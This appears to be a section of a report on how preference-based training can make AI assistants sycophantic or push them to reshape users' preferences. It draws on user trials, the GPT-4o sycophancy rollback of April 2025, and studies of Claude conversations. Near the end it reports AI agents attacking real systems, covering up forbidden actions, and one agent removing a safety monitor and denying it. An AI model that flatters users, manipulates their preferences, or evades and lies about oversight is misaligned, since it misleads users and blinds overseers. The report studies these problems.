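| 228 | Say what support they want from an AI or from someone close | They wanted more emotional support (0.77) and validation (0.64) from people | Practical information |
| 391 | Discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI | The sycophantic AI gave more emotional support (0.54), validation (0.73) and certainty (0.39) | Practical information |
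| 592 | Do the same, then imagine discussing it with someone close | After the sycophantic AI, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18) and felt they had already talked enough (0.26) | – |
| 1,364 | Have 12 conversations over three weeks, or none | With the sycophantic AI, their preference for advice from close friends and family over the AI was weaker (0.19), and they were less satisfied with their social lives (0.20) | Time spent with others, feeling understood by others, intellectual humility |
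| 500 | Try all three versions and pick one | 54.6% picked the sycophantic one | How often people gave useful advice as their reason |

The effects in the three-week trial were small. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The trial did not find that people withdrew from others or thought more highly of themselves.

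The results for helpfulness weaken the encouraging finding from Kirk and colleagues. People rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful than the other two throughout the three weeks, but its advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. The researchers had picked situations in which agreement could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so the higher ratings don't show that the advice was better. Collecting ratings for longer would not have revealed the problem, because people kept rating the sycophantic AI as the most helpful.

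A reward model trained on the choices in the last study would learn to favour the sycophantic version. People who picked that version were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. As with warmth, what a developer learns depends on whether people judge the quality of the advice or say which AI they want to keep talking to.

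Some effects of using an assistant don't show up in ratings of its answers. A user might rate each of ChatGPT's answers highly and still miss the colleague they used to ask for help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI assistants mainly for productivity, to give them up for either one day or fourteen. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and spent more time socialising. Some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI.

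These trials lasted between five days and about a month, and most used models that were no longer the most capable by 2026. No trial included training a policy on the preferences that the assistants had changed. The trials show that using an assistant can change what people want, but not whether a policy would learn to cause such changes because they raise its reward.

### A policy that gains by changing the user

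*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) works out when a policy would have such an incentive. Standard reinforcement learning uses a single reward function to score every action. The paper lets the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ, which may change the next action's score.

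A hypothetical student uses an assistant for essays for two weeks. Each week, the assistant either coaches the student or writes the essay. At first the student wants to learn, and values a week of coaching at 6 and a finished essay at 3. After a week of coaching, these values stay the same. After a week in which the assistant writes the essay, the student has lost the habit of writing, and values coaching at 2 and a finished essay at 10.

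Coaching in both weeks earns 6 + 6 = 12, while writing the essays earns 3 + 10 = 13. A policy that maximises the total, with each week scored by the student's preferences at the time, will therefore write the essays. It gives up 3 points in the first week to give the student a preference that is easier to satisfy.

More generally, if changing the user costs c once and gains g in every later period, it pays over T periods when

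(T − 1) · g > c.

For the student, c is 3 and g is 4, so two weeks are enough. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He values the first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he values each further exposure at 100. Influencing him therefore breaks even after two periods and yields a net gain from the third. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with one irreversible change of preferences. Changing the user is always optimal over a long enough period if the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it.

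Standard RLHF avoids this incentive by scoring one answer at a time, but no single planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust the system less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it.

The essay example also depends on numbers that cannot be determined from comparisons. If both of the student's original values were 2 points higher, coaching would be worth 8 and a finished essay 5. The student would make the same choices in each state of mind, but coaching in both weeks would now earn 16 and writing the essays 15, so the policy would coach. When a reward model is trained only on comparisons, an arbitrary constant could therefore determine whether a policy that plans over several weeks earns more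 reward by changing its user's preferences.

### The earlier self or the later one

Developers might avoid the problem by scoring all the assistant's actions by a single set of preferences. They would then need a rule for deciding which set to use. For the student, the choice of rule changes the result as follows.

| Preferences that count | Coaching in both weeks | Writing both essays |
|---|---|---|
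| Initial: those at the start | 12 | 6 |
| Current: those at the start of each week | 12 | 13 |
| Final: those at the end | 12 | 20 |

Using the student's initial preferences gives the result that most teachers would want, but only because the student started out wanting to learn. If the student had first used the assistant in a desperate exam week, the same rule would favour having it write the student's essays for ever, even after the student came to regret it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot whose reward model reflects a user's preferences at the start of treatment, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

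Relying on initial preferences also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave them alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this goes against everything he wants by then.

The argument for using final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight, as the simulated shoppers did. But this rule gives an assistant the most freedom to change its user, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. In the essay example, it favours writing by 10 to 6 even over a single week. According to Carroll and colleagues, standard RLHF resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. They can then prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or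 hides information. This would help explain why models trained this way become sycophantic.

Using informed preferences, the ones a person would have with better knowledge and clearer thinking, would rule out a preference based on a falsehood, such as Bob's. But somebody has to decide what the informed person would want, and the student may know all the facts and still prefer a finished essay. Serving a fixed set of even informed preferences can also lead the person to reject them, as in the poet's case.

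People's intuitions about such cases depend on details that the numbers don't include. The student's numbers could also describe a patient who at first values a week of rest at 6 and a week of physiotherapy at 3, and after a week of exercises values rest at 2 and physiotherapy at 10. Most people would want an assistant to encourage this patient. A rule against changing what users want would forbid this encouragement as well as the ghostwriting, along with much of what teachers and therapists do.

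Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find serious faults in each. The most cautious rule lets an assistant act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied as if the assistant had done nothing. In Bob's case, this rule allows the assistant only to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues still expect that developers can build acceptable assistants, because people help friends through changing preferences without a theory of whose preferences count.

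In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest governing how preferences change instead of choosing one set to satisfy. An assistant could influence its user within limits, provided it did not manipulate the user and the user endorsed the change on reflection. They also distinguish short-term wants from goals, from commitments that are part of a person's identity, and from lasting values. In these terms, writing the essay satisfies a want at the expense of a goal. But the test of reflection still requires choosing between the student's earlier and later selves, because the student who wanted to learn would reject the change, while the one who has grown used to finished essays might endorse it.

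## What deployed assistants show

In the trials of warm and sycophantic models, researchers chose how each model would behave. Training can also make a deployed assistant sycophantic without anyone intending it. This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

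That account, dated 2 May, was OpenAI's second. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that first-session ratings overstate how much people will like a warm model later.

According to the second account, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several weighted reward signals. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included more recent data and changes to memory.

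A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing it with another, and it comes from the person who asked the question rather than a paid worker. OpenAI found the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI established that the released model was noticeably more sycophantic and that its tests had missed this. It was less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably added to the effect. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

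Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose a candid answer initially scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training makes the flattering answer more likely.

Neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much that data contributed. They also don't identify the primary reward signal. If that signal was a reward model trained on paid workers' comparisons, as in InstructGPT, the episode is stronger evidence against using raw user approval than against using comparisons in general.

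Before release, the model's scores on OpenAI's standard test sets generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. User approval was part of both the training target and the A/B test, so the test was unlikely to expose a fault in the target.

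OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, because the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial rated the sycophantic model as more helpful throughout three weeks.

### Risky conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could harm users by leading them to believe something false, make a value judgement that was not really their own, or act against their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an assistant could wrongly tell them that the area is scrubland, press them to put jobs before nature, or draft a public comment that misstates their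 view.

Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such distortion. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the exact rates are uncertain.

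Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. This roughly fits the argument about narrow tasks. But the pattern would probably appear however developers had trained the assistant, because conversations about code contain fewer value judgements to distort.

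Where the risk was to a user's beliefs, the assistant had usually agreed with something the user already thought, such as that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. It had rarely made up facts. Where the risk was to value judgements, people had typically asked for a verdict, such as whether their partner was manipulating them, and the assistant had given one. Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened, with people adopting false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their values in 0.018%. Some of them had sent a message that the assistant wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following an assistant's advice may never tell it.

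Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. When the harm seemed to have already happened, approval was above average if users had adopted a false belief, but well below average if they had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that was not their own.

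The low ratings are partly a product of the method, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify these cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, and suggest that waiting for later feedback, which helped the simulated shoppers in *RLHS*, works only if people find out they were wrong.

### Testing a reward model for the same bias

If users approve of risky conversations, a reward model trained on human preferences might score them highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a risky reply, for instance by asking the assistant to confirm a doubtful claim. They kept the 360 most likely to draw such replies from a smaller model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each,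 without those instructions, and the reward model picked the best from sets of up to 32.

If 30% of the replies to a prompt are risky, a reward model whose scores don't depend on risk will pick a risky reply 30% of the time, however many it chooses from. With four replies to choose from, a model that always scores risky replies lower will pick one only when all four are risky, which happens 0.8% of the time. A model that always scores them higher will pick one 76% of the time.

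Anthropic's reward model behaved most like the indifferent one. As it chose from more replies, the share of risky ones among its picks did not change substantially. Training against it on these prompts would therefore do little to encourage or remove the behaviour. This result is better than the users' ratings would suggest, and it supports OpenAI's belief that other reward signals can offset the bias in thumbs data.

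The test has several weaknesses. The prompts were artificial, and Sonnet 4.5 had already finished its own training, so its replies may have contained little of what earlier training had discouraged. Picking the best of 32 replies is also milder than full reinforcement learning, which can exploit errors that a small search misses. And the AI judge counted a direct answer to a moral question as risky when the user had left the judgement to Claude, though someone who asks whether it was wrong to miss a friend's wedding may just want an opinion.

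### Why usage data cannot identify the cause

Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of risky conversations more often, but this correlation could arise even if risk made no one more likely to approve. Suppose half the people who ask for relationship advice are trusting. They give a thumbs-up to 80% of their conversations whatever the assistant does, and 20% of their conversations are risky because they ask it to decide for them. The other half are sceptical, approve of 60%, and have risky conversations 5% of the time. Risky conversations then have an approval rate of 76%, compared with 70% overall. The pattern held in every subject area, so differences between subject areas do not explain it, but differences between people still could.

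Even if users prefer risky replies, that preference does not show that training on comparisons produced them. Claude learned from human-written text before anyone compared its answers, and plenty of that text is flattering. Its later training used several methods, and the study had no version of Claude trained without comparisons. Risky conversations became more common among rated conversations during 2025, rising sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. But the rise took several months, and users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

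The GPT-4o episode is stronger evidence that training was the cause, because the behaviour appeared as soon as OpenAI released a newly trained version. But that version included several changes. To isolate the effect of comparisons, a developer would have to train one assistant with comparison data and another without it, keep everything else the same, and assign users to them at random.

### Written specifications as the target

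OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents describing how they want a general assistant to behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec ranks instructions by authority. A few hard rules apply to everyone, so no user can get help making a bomb. Most other rules are defaults that developers and users can change. For example, a user can override a default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them.

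The model may adapt its default tone to preferences it infers from the conversation, but it should depart from its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction. With comparisons, however, raters who like agreement can raise the reward for agreeable answers even if nobody decided that the model should be less objective.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to work out what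 someone wants. The model should not take a one-sided view just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns both against optimising for "immediate approval" and against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually think as a decision the user has already made. This resembles the good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, and it offers a practical way to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences.

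Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, and criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to show what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI accepts that greater intelligence will not settle trade-offs between values, and gives this as a reason to write them down where people can dispute them.

Anthropic relies more on character and judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (lead authors Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) is written mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. Claude's earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026). When Anthropic announced the new one, it argued that explaining its reasons made training more likely to instil good values.

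### How far written principles carry over

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question how far reward models generalise, and the same doubt applies to written principles. A principle can cover a situation that no training example covers, but this helps only if the trained model applies the principle in that situation.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared ways of reducing misconduct in older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could do something harmful. Training on situations close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. The researchers consider this risky because the test then no longer reveals the remaining problems.

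Training on very different material worked better. After a model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct on the test fell to about zero. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut misconduct by more than two thirds, even though they were unrelated to the test situations. Examples of good behaviour alone were often not enough. The best methods also taught the model to explain why one action was better than another, or gave it a fuller description of Claude's character.

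A related experiment suggests why explanations help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had read about. An assistant trained on examples of telling job applicants that their cover letters are weak might be learning honesty or harshness, because the examples fit both, much as a 73% choice rate in a set of comparisons can fit opposite rewards. A written explanation can specify which value the examples are meant to teach.

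Training directly against a known fault can also reduce it outside the tests used in training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for and in audits with longer conversations. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This approach worked better than Kutasov and colleagues' training on near copies of a test, possibly because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once. However, it only works if a fault already has a good benchmark, and in April 2025 OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy before release.

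Experience with deployed models is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

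These findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training carry over further than others on particular tests of misconduct, while Lindsey was judging alignment training as a whole. On this evidence, good behaviour in training may not extend to new situations, whether a model is trained on written principles or on comparisons. OpenAI's explanation, that a model can produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, applies to both methods. Tests of misconduct also don't measure whether an assistant gives someone good advice over several years, which is the harder part of the task for a general assistant.

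### What comparisons still do

Written specifications have not replaced comparisons. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often train on synthetic data generated from a specification or constitution, but human feedback still plays a central role. OpenAI treats the Model Spec as a description of the behaviour it wants, not as instructions for training. The company says no single method can teach all of it, because following instructions, respecting safety limits and having a suitable personality often require different techniques.

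Comparisons seem best suited to the parts of an assistant's behavior that people can judge by reading two answers, such as tone and layout, where mistakes usually do the user little harm. In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed rules on style so that style could adapt to what people prefer. A specification can also give a person or an AI judge a narrower question, such as which of two answers better follows a given principle.

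However, a written principle does not supply missing context. OpenAI observes that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. A judge who reads only the conversation lacks the same information.

Side-by-side preferences can also influence which models OpenAI releases, because it collects them, among other results, in its A/B tests. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to holding back a model over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement.
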